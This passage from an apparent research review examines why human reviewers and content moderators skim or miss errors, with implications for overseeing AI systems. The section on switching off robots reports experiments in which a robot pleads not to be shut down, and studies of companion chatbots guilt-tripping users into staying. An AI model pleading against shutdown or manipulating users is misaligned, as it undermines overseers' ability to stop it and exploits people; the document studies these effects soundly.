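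A much larger experiment, reported in *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, gave nearly the same figure, with 811 people choosing the easier option 65% of the time. Those with higher IQ scores avoided effort slightly more, so lack of ability is unlikely to explain the preference. An employer would also struggle to screen for it with a questionnaire. Kool and colleagues found in a sample of 50 that people who rated their own self-control as low avoided effort more, but *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* found no such relation among 217 people.

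These experiments show that people prefer easier work when choosing it has no downside. A reviewer faces a different choice, because taking a shortcut may let an error through. Kool and colleagues found that incentives affected how much people avoided the harder option, and other research is consistent with this. In an experiment from *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, people choosing a film to watch made little effort if every film on offer was attractive and more if a good one was harder to find. This looks like the reasonable use of effort that the models in the previous section describe.

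### Whether the effort itself feels bad

People can avoid a task without disliking it. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) looked at what people said they felt. It combined 170 studies, covering 358 tasks and 4,670 people, from military staff to students. All the studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how hard they worked mentally and how frustrated, irritated or stressed they felt. For each extra point of effort on a 100-point scale, ratings of these negative feelings rose by 0.85 points on average.

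The relation held for varied and repetitive tasks, with or without feedback, and for experienced and inexperienced people. It was weaker in studies from Asia, though still clear. But negative feelings averaged only 35 out of 100, so most of the tasks were not very unpleasant. If tedious review resembles these tasks, it is more likely to produce mild, steady reluctance than a strong urge to escape.

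Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, doubt that the data show effort is unpleasant in itself. They argue that the questionnaire's effort item measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely people think, and a hard task can be frustrating because people keep failing at it. They add that the studies may not have included thinking that people do for its own sake, where theories of motivation predict that more effort goes with better feelings. David and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, suggesting that people enjoy chess because the sense of mastery or the pleasure of winning outweighs the strain of thinking. However, they compare different tasks, so they can't tell whether effort causes the bad feeling or difficulty causes both.

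Every demanding review will be somewhat unpleasant if effort itself causes the discomfort. But if the discomfort comes from failure and lack of choice, clearer instructions or some control over the work might remove much of it without making the review less thorough.

Feelings also change during a task. *Mental effort and discomfort* (Hsu, Propp and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 401 people rated their effort and discomfort while they worked on a demanding memory task. As the task went on, they reported less effort and more discomfort. If effort were the only source of discomfort, the two should have fallen together. People may have eased off because the task felt worse and worse, as they would if they were averse to it. It is equally possible that they learned to do the task with less effort while growing bored with it.

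### Boredom

Boredom may make people less inclined to avoid work. Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht point out in *Do humans prefer cognitive effort over doing nothing* that experiments usually offer a choice between a harder task and an easier one. When they offered a choice between a mental task and doing nothing, they found little sign that people avoided the effort.

Some people will even accept pain to break the monotony. In *Just Think*, Wilson and colleagues (2014) left people alone in a bare room for 15 minutes with nothing to do except, if they wished, press a button that gave them an electric shock. Among those who had said beforehand that they would pay to avoid the shock, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once. Curiosity may explain some of the presses, but the participants had already felt the shock once.

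A bored reviewer is therefore more likely to look for something else to do than to sit idle. The programmer in the first section, for example, watched YouTube while a coding agent worked. This suggests that making review easier could backfire. If a system leaves the overseer with only an occasional click, the work takes less effort but also holds less of their attention, and other activities become more tempting. Wu and colleagues discuss a theory that effort feels bad because it keeps people from something more rewarding. On that theory, a phone on the desk makes a dull transcript more tiring to read.

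### The trouble with the idea of a reserve that runs down

A popular explanation for why reviewers take shortcuts late in the day is that they have used up their self-control, an idea psychologists call ego depletion. In a well-known 1998 experiment, Baumeister and colleagues asked hungry students to eat radishes and leave chocolate biscuits alone. These students later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle much sooner than students who had been free to eat the biscuits. Resisting the biscuits seemed to have used up self-control that the students also needed for the puzzle.

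Large replications failed to reproduce the effect that hundreds of studies had appeared to show. Hagger and colleagues (2016) coordinated 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants and found an effect close to zero. Vohs and colleagues (2021) tested it again in 36 laboratories with about 3,500 participants and also found almost no effect, although many of the researchers had expected one.

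Research on whether mental work weakens later physical exercise has a similar problem. *Mental Fatigue Might Be Not So Bad for Exercise Performance After All* (Holgado, Sanabria and colleagues, 2020) found a moderate average effect, but also signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. A later analysis, *Assessing the Evidential Value of Mental Fatigue and Exercise Research*, found an average effect of 0.54 standard deviations. One correction for publication bias reduced it to 0.36, and most of the others left no statistically significant effect.

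These failures cast doubt on the idea that a morning of difficult decisions drains a general store of willpower and so causes careless review in the afternoon. They do not cast doubt on the vigilance decrement, which concerns performance on one continuous task and has been observed many times. If inspectors do worse late in a working day, hunger, a wish to go home or a growing backlog might explain it just as well as depleted willpower. An employer who assumes that willpower is the problem may schedule more breaks when the reviewers need more varied work or a reason to care about the result.

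### Recruiters with good and bad AI

Most of the experiments so far used students or volunteers and no AI. Dell'Acqua tested 181 professional recruiters on a task close to their normal work. They charged about $40 an hour on average, and each received a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They read 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so the right answers were known.

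One group had no AI. The other groups received AI recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and the instructions stated roughly how accurate their AI was. Recruiters practiced on the first 12 applications, with feedback after each decision. The main results come from the other 32 applications and exclude recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's accuracy | Time per application | Correct decisions |
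|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Always right | 19 seconds | 85% |

Dell'Acqua calls the behaviour of the recruiters with the 85% system "falling asleep at the wheel". They spent far less time on each application than those with the weaker system, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal parts of an application did not clearly differ between the groups. The weaker AI seems to have made people work harder than usual, rather than the better AI making them less attentive, perhaps because those with the weaker AI had to settle disagreements between its advice and their own reading.

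The evidence that better AI led to worse decisions is also weak. When decisions were scored simply as right or wrong, the gap between 74% and 75% could easily be due to chance. The gap was larger on a measure that also included recruiters' confidence in each decision, but even then it was of borderline statistical significance.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes the more basic objection that the recruiters would have done better on this task to check less, or not at all. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, while the recruiters who used it were right about 74% of the time, so they must have spoiled more good recommendations than they corrected bad ones. Collins also notes that the instructions praised the two systems in slightly different words, so it is unclear whether recruiters reacted to the accuracy figures or to the wording. He expects the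 difference in time to replicate, but not the difference in accuracy.

The objection is convincing when all mistakes are equally serious and the human knows little that the AI does not. But oversight is often meant to catch rare, very harmful mistakes. A reviewer who adds nothing on 999 ordinary cases may still be worth having if they stop one disastrous payment. The recruiters' results are weak evidence about such cases, because no application was much more dangerous to get wrong than another.

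The experiment also includes a small example in which less inspection did no visible harm. In the first half of the main task, recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 12 seconds longer per application than the group without AI. In the second half they spent only 8 seconds longer, but their accuracy hardly changed. They may have become bored and started to skim, or they may have learned which parts of an application were worth reading. Dell'Acqua asked the recruiters in a closing questionnaire whether they had enjoyed the task. Their answers might have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but the paper does not report them.

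## Experiments with distressing and eerie material

A person who reviews images of violence may dread the next one and look at it only briefly or not at all. To test this, researchers have to measure what participants miss as well as how they feel. Many experiments with distressing material measured only feelings, because researchers ran them to find ways to protect content moderators, who report high rates of distress.

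### A simulated moderation job

Psychologists at Flinders University in Australia built a short version of a content moderator's job. Participants learn rules based on Facebook's standards, such as bans on images of torture and animal abuse, and answer practice questions. They then view 32 images one at a time and decide whether each breaks a rule and, if so, which one. About three-quarters of the images are unpleasant. The rest are neutral, such as a cat, or ambiguous, such as a woman crying.

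Participants rate their mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then read an unrelated article for five minutes and press a key whenever one of the images comes to mind involuntarily. Psychologists call these memories intrusions, a common symptom of post-traumatic stress disorder.

The task reliably upsets people. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) gave it to 202 online workers in *No Evidence of Protection*, and average anxiety rose from 9.3 to 14.3 on a scale from 6 to 24. Negative feelings rose from 12.4 to 17.6 on a scale from 10 to 50, a clear increase, though most people stayed near the bottom of the scale. Participants averaged almost ten intrusions each. A working moderator may see hundreds of images a day for years, so the simulation is a mild version of the real job.

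### Blurred images and imaginary glass

Meta, which owns Facebook, lets its moderators blur disturbing images or remove the colour. The Flinders group tested both options in two experiments. In the first, they randomly assigned 309 people to see disturbing images blurred, in greyscale or unaltered. Mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups, and the number of intrusions did not clearly differ. People who saw blurred images reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which may explain why blurring did not clearly help.

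In the second experiment, 365 people chose their own format before they started. Only 14% chose blur and 16% chose greyscale. About half of those who chose the unaltered images said they wanted their decisions to be accurate. People who chose blur or greyscale felt no better afterwards than the others, and they rated their intrusions as more distressing. The most likely reason is that people who are more easily upset chose these formats more often.

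Some guides for journalists suggest imagining a pane of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. McDonough and colleagues tested this advice by asking 100 participants to follow it, with three reminders during the task, and giving 102 others no such instruction. The two groups had similar changes in mood and anxiety and a similar number of intrusive memories. The glass group rated these memories as somewhat less vivid, at 4.8 out of 7 against 5.6, and also less unwanted and less intrusive. Ratings of how distressing or intense the memories were did not clearly differ. The exercise may dull the memories a little without making the work less upsetting, and the researchers advise against recommending it.

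### Why other researchers found a benefit

Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about blur. They showed each online worker three sexual, three violent and three harmless images. Some workers saw the originals, and others saw them with a fixed medium or strong blur. The other three groups began with a strong blur that they could control. One group used a slider, another clicked on a small area to clear it, and the third moved the mouse over it.

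Workers who could control the blur were about as fast and as accurate as those who saw the originals. The mouse-over version also seemed less exhausting. Only 18% of its users agreed that such work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw the originals and 51% of those who had to click. One questionnaire item, about dreading getting up to face another day on the job, came close to measuring aversion directly. In the mouse-over group 13% agreed with it, compared with 23% of those who saw the originals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

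Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) studied moderators at Google who reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then either greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for another two weeks. Positive feelings rose with greyscale and fell with blur, which the moderators found frustrating. Neither change affected their negative feelings.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because none of the three research teams found that blur or greyscale reduced negative feelings. The benefits were in positive feelings and expected exhaustion. Psychologists usually measure positive and negative feelings on separate scales, and the positive scale covers how alert, active or attentive a person feels. A slider gives the reviewer something to do, which could raise the positive ratings without making a violent image less upsetting.

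The studies also differed in ways that could affect the results. Google's moderators had just spent two weeks with the unaltered images, so they could easily guess what the change was supposed to do. Das and colleagues showed each person only three violent images and asked how they would feel about doing such work as a job. Their workers could also adjust the blur on every image, whereas the Flinders participants made a single choice at the start for the whole set. Control over each image might help in a way that a single choice does not, but Das and colleagues did not measure intrusions, so they could not tell whether it prevents them.

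People's opinions of a protective measure are a poor guide to whether it works. In the second Flinders experiment, two-thirds of those who chose greyscale said it made the images less powerful, but their mood worsened as much as everyone else's. In the bulletproof glass experiment, the 40 people who described the exercise as helpful became more anxious than the 60 who did not. Those 40 may have been more sensitive to begin with and might have felt even worse without the exercise, but the group averages provide no evidence of this.

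### Pleasant pictures and videos

Another approach leaves the disturbing material unchanged but shows reviewers something pleasant during breaks. Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022), in *Awe Versus Aww*, tried this with 387 people, nearly all of whom had worked or volunteered as moderators. Participants spent about 45 minutes picking out racist, sexist and threatening posts, with a 30-second break after every 20 posts. During the breaks they saw baby animals, beautiful landscapes or just the words "Take a break!"

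The pictures did not clearly help moderators with up to two years' experience, and more experienced moderators who saw either kind of picture reported more fatigue and emotional distress than those who saw only the words. These differences were fairly large, at about half a standard deviation for fatigue and somewhat more for distress. Cook and colleagues suggest that the pictures reminded experienced moderators of the innocence they were trying to protect, though they did not measure this. A fault in the survey prevented proper random assignment, so participants chose one of three links instead. The groups may therefore have differed from the start, and the researchers could not check this because they measured feelings only at the end.

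In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) obtained a better result with pleasant videos. They assigned 280 online workers to seven groups of 40. Everyone watched ten clips of car crashes, none showing an injured person, and answered questions about the weather, the location and the number of cars in each. One group also watched six pleasant videos, such as landscapes or baby animals, placed among the crash clips. Another saw the crashes through a filter that made them look like cartoons.

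Among workers who saw only the plain clips, six of ten negative emotions rose significantly. With the pleasant videos, only irritability rose significantly, and with the cartoon filter, none did. A message telling workers that their effort would help prevent accidents seemed to backfire, since nine of the ten rose.

However, Lee and colleagues compared each group's feelings before and after the task but did not test whether the groups differed. With only 40 people in each group, an emotion can rise by a similar amount in two groups and be statistically significant in only one. The contrast with Cook and colleagues' result may also reflect the participants' experience. Lee and colleagues did not select people who had worked as moderators, and in Cook and colleagues' experiment only the more experienced moderators felt worse with the pictures.

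### Whether judging hurts more than looking

A careful reviewer has to think about what an image shows, such as whether a person on the ground is dead or asleep. If thinking about the content made reviewing more unpleasant, reviewers could protect themselves by paying less attention.

*The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (*Current Psychology*, 2026) reports three experiments with disturbing images. In the first two, with 222 and 225 people, one group judged the images' content and the other judged their composition. In the first experiment, people who judged the content had fewer intrusions, and these were less unwanted and less intense. The groups did not differ in the second experiment. In the third, 221 people either judged the content or only looked at the images, and negative feelings rose more among those who only looked.

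Judging the content did not make people feel worse in any of the three experiments. This counts against the idea that careful review is more distressing than cursory review, at least once the reviewer is looking at the image. It fits the second section's model of distress, in which reviewers leave items unopened instead of skimming them. A moderator who keeps the image on the screen but tries not to think about it may not feel any better for doing so.

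The experiments varied the question people answered about an image. They were not designed to test whether looking for longer is worse, which would matter more for video than for still images. A moderator who has to replay a recording of an assault to find out what happened might still suffer more than one who stops after the first few seconds.

### What reviewers missed

McDonough and colleagues reported only how people felt, as did Cook and colleagues. The three experiments on judging and looking also concerned emotional harm. Other experiments provide some evidence of how well people did the work.

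The Flinders group checked accuracy with blur and greyscale as an afterthought. The set included 14 images that nearly everyone agreed broke a rule. Participants flagged an average of 13.4 to 13.7 of them in every format, missing 2% to 4%. This is weak evidence that distress leaves accuracy unharmed, because the violations were obvious and common. The researchers had also excluded from the analysis anyone who missed more than three of the 14, including 15 people in the first experiment. This is a sensible way to screen out people who are not taking part seriously, but it would also remove anyone who found the images so unpleasant that they stopped looking properly.

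Das and colleagues measured how often workers put an image in the right category, which does not separate missed violations from false alarms. Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points with a medium fixed blur and 27 points with a strong one. The Flinders group found no loss of accuracy, probably because they tested their blurred images beforehand and replaced or adjusted any that people could not identify. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, workers answered 22.4 of the 30 questions correctly with the plain clips, 18.0 with blurred clips and 13.2 with the cartoon filter. The filter may have made the clips less upsetting partly by hiding what happened in them.

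In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured missed violations directly, using text. They asked 80 people in South Korea, in four groups of 20, to moderate 100 news comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the original comments. For the other three, the software hid the target of the comment, replaced offensive words with milder ones, or did both and let the reviewer click to see the original. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

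| Version of the comments | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38% | 4% | 18 minutes |
| Target hidden | 46% | 4% | 18 minutes |
| Offensive words softened | 33% | 7% | 26 minutes |
| Both, with the original available | 29% | 13% | 25 minutes |

The group that could reveal the originals had the lowest miss rate but also the most false alarms. By the first section's formulas, its criterion was about 0.3, compared with 0.7 for the group that saw the originals, and its sensitivity was slightly lower. These reviewers therefore seem to have been more willing to delete comments but no better at telling hateful ones from the rest. This is uncertain, because the differences in misses and accuracy were not statistically significant. Individuals varied far more than groups did. Among those who saw the originals, one person deleted 5% of the hateful comments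 and another deleted 98%, which may reflect differences in what they considered hateful more than in how closely they read.

The extra time is what we would expect if harsh language made people hurry. But the softened comments also gave people more to do, because each replacement came with up to three alternative wordings, some of which fitted the sentence awkwardly. The softening did not make people feel better either, as mood and fatigue worsened to a similar degree in all four groups. Even so, 75% of those with only the offensive words softened agreed that this had protected their well-being.

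These experiments fall short of the test described in the first section, which would vary only how unpleasant the work is. Blur, greyscale and softened text mostly did not change how bad people felt, and some versions changed how much they could see.

The pleasant videos in Lee and colleagues' experiment come closest to a fair test of whether distress makes reviewers less accurate, because they may have reduced negative feelings while leaving the crash clips unaltered. Workers who watched them answered 21.1 questions correctly, slightly fewer than the 22.4 for workers who did not. Feeling less upset does not seem to have made people more accurate. But the crash clips were much milder than the material that leads moderators to quit, and workers could answer a question about the weather without looking closely at the worst moment of a clip.

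There is also some evidence that people do not avoid looking. Most of the Flinders participants chose to see disturbing images unaltered. In another experiment, which used a mock Instagram feed with warning screens over sensitive images, about 85% of participants uncovered the first screened image and 53% uncovered every one. Curiosity may explain these choices, as may a sense of duty in the moderation task. But people who volunteer for a short study after a warning about its content are probably less averse than average, and they can leave at any time. A moderator who needs the wage may be much more averse and unable to leave. In that case, deciding quickly on each image is one of the few ways to see less of the material.

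### Machines that seem almost human

Research on eeriness began with robots. In a 1970 essay, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to a robot as it becomes more humanlike, until it looks almost human and the warmth turns to unease. The warmth returns only when the likeness is nearly perfect. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley. One of his examples was an artificial hand that looks real but feels cold when someone shakes it.

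Mori proposed the uncanny valley without testing it, and later tests had mixed results, partly because many used artificial blends of human and robot faces. In *Navigating a Social World with Robot Partners*, Mathur and Reichling (2016) used the faces of 80 real robots and found the predicted dip in how much people liked them. The effect also influenced how far people trusted the robots in an investment game. A reviewer who checks synthetic faces or videos might well feel this kind of unease, but most AI oversight involves text, which has no almost-human appearance to cause it.

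In *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) propose an explanation of eeriness that could apply to text. They distinguish two abilities that people see in minds. Agency is the ability to plan and act, and experience is the ability to have feelings such as hunger or fear. They argue that a machine becomes unnerving when it seems to have experience, which people regard as essential to humans and lacking in machines.

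In the first experiment, people watched a video of a robot filmed either from the front, showing its human-like face, or from behind, showing only wires and electrical parts. The face was more unnerving, and this unease was linked to a stronger impression that the robot could feel. In a second experiment, participants read about a powerful computer. A computer that could feel unnerved them more than one that could act on its own or an ordinary one, even though no face was shown. In a third experiment, people were also disturbed by a man who could not feel.

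If this is right, a transcript in which a chatbot says it is frightened could be eerie even though it is only words. *Venturing into the Uncanny Valley of Mind* (Stein and Ohler, 2017) gives some support for this. Participants who watched two virtual characters have a sympathetic conversation found it eerier if they believed the characters were computers acting on their own than if they believed people controlled them or had written the script. However, text may have a weaker effect than a face or a voice. In a small experiment, *In the Shades of the Uncanny Valley* (Ciechanowski et al., 2019), people found a plain text chatbot less uncanny than one with an animated human figure.

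All these experiments except the investment game measured feelings or impressions. None of them gave participants errors to find. Someone who feels uneasy about a strange transcript might skip it, but might equally suspect that something is wrong with the system and read on, which would be useful in oversight.

### Switching off a robot that objects

Eeriness and sympathy could also interfere after the reading, when a reviewer has to stop the system. In the closest experiments, people had to turn off a robot. Bartneck and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!*, had participants play a game with a small robot and then switch it off by turning a dial. Participants hesitated for about 35 seconds if the robot had been clever and agreeable, and about 12 seconds if it had been neither.

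In *Do a Robot's Social Skills and Its Objection Discourage Interacting People from Switching the Robot Off?* (Horstmann and colleagues, 2018), participants worked with a small humanoid robot on tasks such as planning a weekly schedule. The robot was chatty and friendly with some and businesslike with others. At the end, the experimenter told participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. The robot then begged 43 of them not to and said it was scared that it would not get light again.

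Thirteen of the 43 people whose robot objected to being switched off left it on, a far larger share than among those who heard no objection. The other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot had not objected. Some of those who left it on felt sorry for the robot, and others were afraid of doing something wrong. People hesitated longest when a businesslike robot objected, perhaps because the sudden emotion did not fit its earlier behaviour. This matters for oversight because most systems that people supervise are businesslike, and a plea from one would be unexpected.

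The experiment shows that a machine's plea can make some people reluctant to intervene, but it does not show that they would neglect a duty, because the experimenter had left the choice to them and the robot was harmless. Someone supervising an agent that is about to delete a company's records has a strong reason to stop it, whatever it writes. Hesitation could still matter if the agent acts within seconds. A reviewer who hesitates resembles the one in the first section who recognises flawed work but is reluctant to flag it.

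Written pleas can also keep people engaged. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. Some respond to a goodbye by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user will miss. In controlled chats, such replies led people to stay longer and produced up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did. An overseer might likewise read a pleading transcript more closely than a dull one, even if it made them uncomfortable. But the people in these chats were deciding only whether to leave, and they did not have to act on what they read.

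## What content moderators and AI data workers report

Researchers have surveyed professional content moderators about how they feel and interviewed them about how they cope with the work, but very few have also checked what the moderators overlook.

### How distressed moderators are

Three surveys used the CORE-10, a questionnaire with ten statements about the past week, covering anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, everyday functioning and risk to oneself. People score each statement from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 40. A score of 10 or below is in the normal range, 13 or more is associated with clinical depression, and 25 or more indicates severe distress. None of the statements are about work, so the score measures a person's distress without identifying its cause.

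Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, recruited moderators through professional networks and social media. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed moderators at one company in the entertainment industry, and 160 of about 200 replied. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa, nearly all of whom had worked on TikTok or for Meta, and interviewed 15 of them.

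| Survey | Who answered | Level of distress counted | Share at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spence and colleagues | 188 moderators, many in Europe | Moderate or worse | 35% |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 moderators, mostly in Asia | Moderate or worse | 24% |
| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 current and former moderators in Africa | Moderate-to-severe or worse | 55% |

All three papers use the phrase "moderate to severe", but apparently for different ranges of scores. Spence and DeMarco divide everyone into healthy, low-to-mild and moderate-to-severe groups, so their top group must include people whose distress was only moderate. Abdelkadir and colleagues exclude those people from their group, which starts at a score of about 20. The African moderators were therefore even worse off, relative to the others, than the percentages show. They scored 21.9 on average, compared with 10.7 at the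 entertainment company.

Part of that gap comes from who answered. About 62% of the African sample had already left moderation, including all 49 people who had worked for Meta, and those 49 averaged 25.9. The researchers did not recruit Meta's current moderators because they feared the company might be watching them closely. Current TikTok moderators averaged 17.2, which is a fairer comparison with the 10.7 and still much higher.

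Former TikTok moderators were more distressed than current ones, with an average score of 21.1. Abdelkadir and colleagues take this as a sign of lasting harm, but it could also mean that the most distressed people leave. Unemployment may also make former moderators feel worse, since those who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who had not. If the most distressed do leave, surveys of current staff understate how distressing the job is, and the remaining reviewers are those who tolerate it best.

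### How far to trust the scores

Researchers do not agree on what to measure. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2024) examined 143 studies that had tested psychological questionnaires in related occupations. It found 12 measures that researchers could adapt for content reviewers, but there were serious gaps in the evidence that these work in the countries where many reviewers live. The review also distinguishes questionnaires that help a clinician diagnose one person from those that help a researcher understand a workplace, since a questionnaire that works well for one purpose may work badly for the other.

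Even the normal score on the CORE-10 is uncertain. Spence and DeMarco cite an average of 4.7 for the general population, while Abdelkadir and colleagues cite 9.9. Moderators at the entertainment company had distress scores more than twice the first average but barely above the second.

Questionnaire results can also differ greatly from diagnoses made in interviews. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled ordinary data or provided technical support. Five moderators scored high enough on a questionnaire for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, but trained interviewers diagnosed it in only one. The interviewers did find more problems among moderators than in the comparison group, including a current mood disorder in three moderators and none of the others. The distress seems real, but the survey percentages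 don't measure how many moderators have a disorder.

### Distress from the material and distress from the job

Not all of this distress is a reaction to the review work itself.

The material clearly plays a part in moderators' distress. At the entertainment company, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex, moderators who saw something distressing every day scored 16.9 on average, compared with 12.7 for those who saw it weekly or monthly and 12.3 for those who saw it less often. In Spence and colleagues' survey, moderators with daily exposure also reported more distress. But the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for whether moderators had supportive colleagues, heard that their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between distress and the number of hours a day people spent on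 disturbing content, perhaps because most spent only a few.

The African interviewees described troubles that had little to do with the content they reviewed. Many had moved abroad for the job and were living on expired work permits. One said his heart failed him whenever he saw a police officer. Others could not live on their pay, and confidentiality agreements stopped them from telling their families what they did. A person in that position would probably score high on the CORE-10 even if they reviewed only harmless material.

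Moderation can also be better for wellbeing than other work. Of the 89 moderators at the entertainment company who had previously worked in customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved since the move. A high distress score is therefore weak evidence that a moderator wants to avoid looking at the material, and a low score may be due more to a decent employer than to mild material.

### How moderators protect themselves

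*The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (Spence and Bifulco, 2023) reports interviews with 11 people who had reviewed child sexual abuse material. Many had learned to shut off their feelings during their first months in the job. One concentrated on analysing the material and thought of it as something like a television series. Others tried not to think about what had happened to the child before or after the recording. Moderators in Africa described much the same thing, and one said he was "in another self" at work.

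This kind of detachment doesn't necessarily cause misses. A moderator can watch every second of a video without dwelling on the victim, and being calm may make their judgement more accurate. But detachment could lead to misses if it turns into numbness. A former Meta moderator said that things that should never seem normal had come to seem normal. Someone in that state would still recognise a picture of child abuse, but might need more convincing that a borderline post was cruel or shocking, which would be a rise in their criterion, as described in the first section. This effect is plausible, but the interviews can't confirm it.

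Many other coping habits do not change how moderators inspect material. *Content moderator coping strategies*, which analyses the 2024 survey sample, reports that more than 80% of the moderators talked to colleagues about distressing things at work, and that those who did were less distressed. People also took smoking breaks, ate chocolate or stayed at home for a few days after a particularly bad case, and some quit. One moderator told Spence and Bifulco that turnover was higher in teams that handled the most traumatic content. Quitting protects the person and does not directly cause reviewers to miss anything, but it may leave the hardest material to the least experienced reviewers.

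Habits that reduce what the reviewer sees or hears are the most likely to cause misses. Spence, Martellozzo and DeMarco (2022), in *Coping strategies for content moderators*, recommend that employers let moderators mute content or make it smaller. Whether this causes a miss depends on the violation. A moderator who mutes a video of a beating will still see the beating, but will not hear a threat that someone makes off camera. A moderator may recognise nudity in a small picture but be unable to read a slogan on a flag. A former TikTok moderator complained that a tool which greyed out parts of images made her miss violations. Strong blur similarly reduced accuracy in the trials described earlier.

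Drug use could also affect detection. In the African survey, 28% said they were still using drugs or medication to cope with their mental health, and some interviewees described using them to get through the work. Because the figure includes medication, it does not show how many people reviewed content while impaired.

Abdelkadir and colleagues report that African moderators sometimes watch videos at twice the normal speed, and attribute this to the volume of work. Moderators might also speed up videos to shorten an unpleasant experience, but a log of playback speeds would look the same in either case. An employer therefore could not conclude from fast playback that a moderator was averse to the material.

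Looking away would be the plainest evidence of aversion, but these interviews contain no clear account of someone who looked away and then passed the item. The lack of such accounts is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since a moderator who admitted it would be confessing to misconduct. One of Spence and Bifulco's interviewees described watching more than the job required, out of a sense of responsibility to stay with a child who was alone in a recording, even years after the event.

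### Quotas, accuracy scores and bans on skipping

Employers expect moderators to work both quickly and accurately. Gonzalez and Matias cite reports of a platform that expected 900 videos a day at 15 seconds each, and another that expected a decision every 55 seconds, or more than 500 in an eight-hour shift. Moderators may also have to be right more than 95% of the time when their employer audits their decisions, so taking longer to avoid mistakes can mean missing the quota. One moderator told Spence and Bifulco about being called into the office for missing a quota, and thought the manager should try watching the material.

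Some moderators are not allowed to skip an item, however graphic it is. Another of Spence and Bifulco's interviewees, who owned a dog, could not bear images of people abusing animals but at one point had to review them. A ban on skipping ensures that somebody decides every case, but it leaves a reviewer who cannot face an item with no honest way to pass it to someone else. The quickest way to stop looking at the item is then to decide at once.

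A quick decision about disturbing material can be correct, because the worst images often break a rule so obviously that one glance is enough. In less clear cases, a moderator who wants the material off the screen may remove it to be safe, which would be a false alarm if it broke no rule. Moderators are more likely to miss a violation when it comes late in a long video, or when an innocent-looking phrase is a threat in context. So distress might make reviewers remove too much, while boredom makes them approve too much. A study that counted only missed violations could overlook the effect of distress.

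Accuracy scores discourage some of these quick exits, because moderators may have to name the rule an item breaks as well as remove the item. Measures of activity discourage them much less. A TikTok moderator described finishing the 20 videos assigned for an hour and then repeatedly refreshing an empty queue, because managers sent warnings to anyone whose recorded time on the system fell too low. His record would show a busy hour whether or not he had watched the videos properly.

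### People who label and test AI systems

Some moderators have done similar work on AI. Abdelkadir and colleagues recount that, as press reports revealed in 2023, Kenyan workers at Sama, an outsourcing company that also moderated Facebook, labelled written descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI. OpenAI used the labels to help screen out such content from ChatGPT. Greying out images doesn't help with written material, because labellers have to read a passage to judge it and can see less of it only by skimming.

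A labeller's mistake also has different consequences from a moderator's. If a moderator misses an abusive post, it stays online until somebody reports it, but if a labeller marks an abusive passage as harmless, the filter is trained on that error. One wrong label among thousands probably matters little. But if many labellers skim the same kind of passage, such as long stories that turn violent near the end, the filter could learn to allow them.

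People who test AI systems by playing an abuser have the further burden of thinking up and writing the harmful requests, sometimes over many turns of conversation. A moderator can analyse a video from a distance, which is presumably harder for someone writing an abuser's messages. But the tester may know that no real person was hurt. Gonzalez and Matias point out that in safety evaluations there may be no real situation to intervene in, and that reviewers may not know the material is generated. Knowing it is artificial could make the work easier to bear, but it could also weaken the sense of protecting somebody, which helps many moderators keep going.

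Gauthier and colleagues say that similar mental health risks are emerging among red-teamers, but they did not study any. Their comparison group suggests that data work without graphic content can be unhealthy too. Of the 26 data labellers and technical support workers, 31% had questionnaire scores indicating probable depression, and 38% reported hazardous drinking, compared with 11% of the moderators. The group was small and mixed two jobs, so the figures cannot show whether tedious labelling was to blame, and dealing with angry customers would explain them equally well.

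### Whether feeling upset helps a reviewer notice harm

*Content moderator coping strategies* summarises the media scholar Amit Pinchevski's argument that moderators can recognise disturbing content because it disturbs them. On this account, a reviewer who felt nothing would lack one of the signals that something is wrong.

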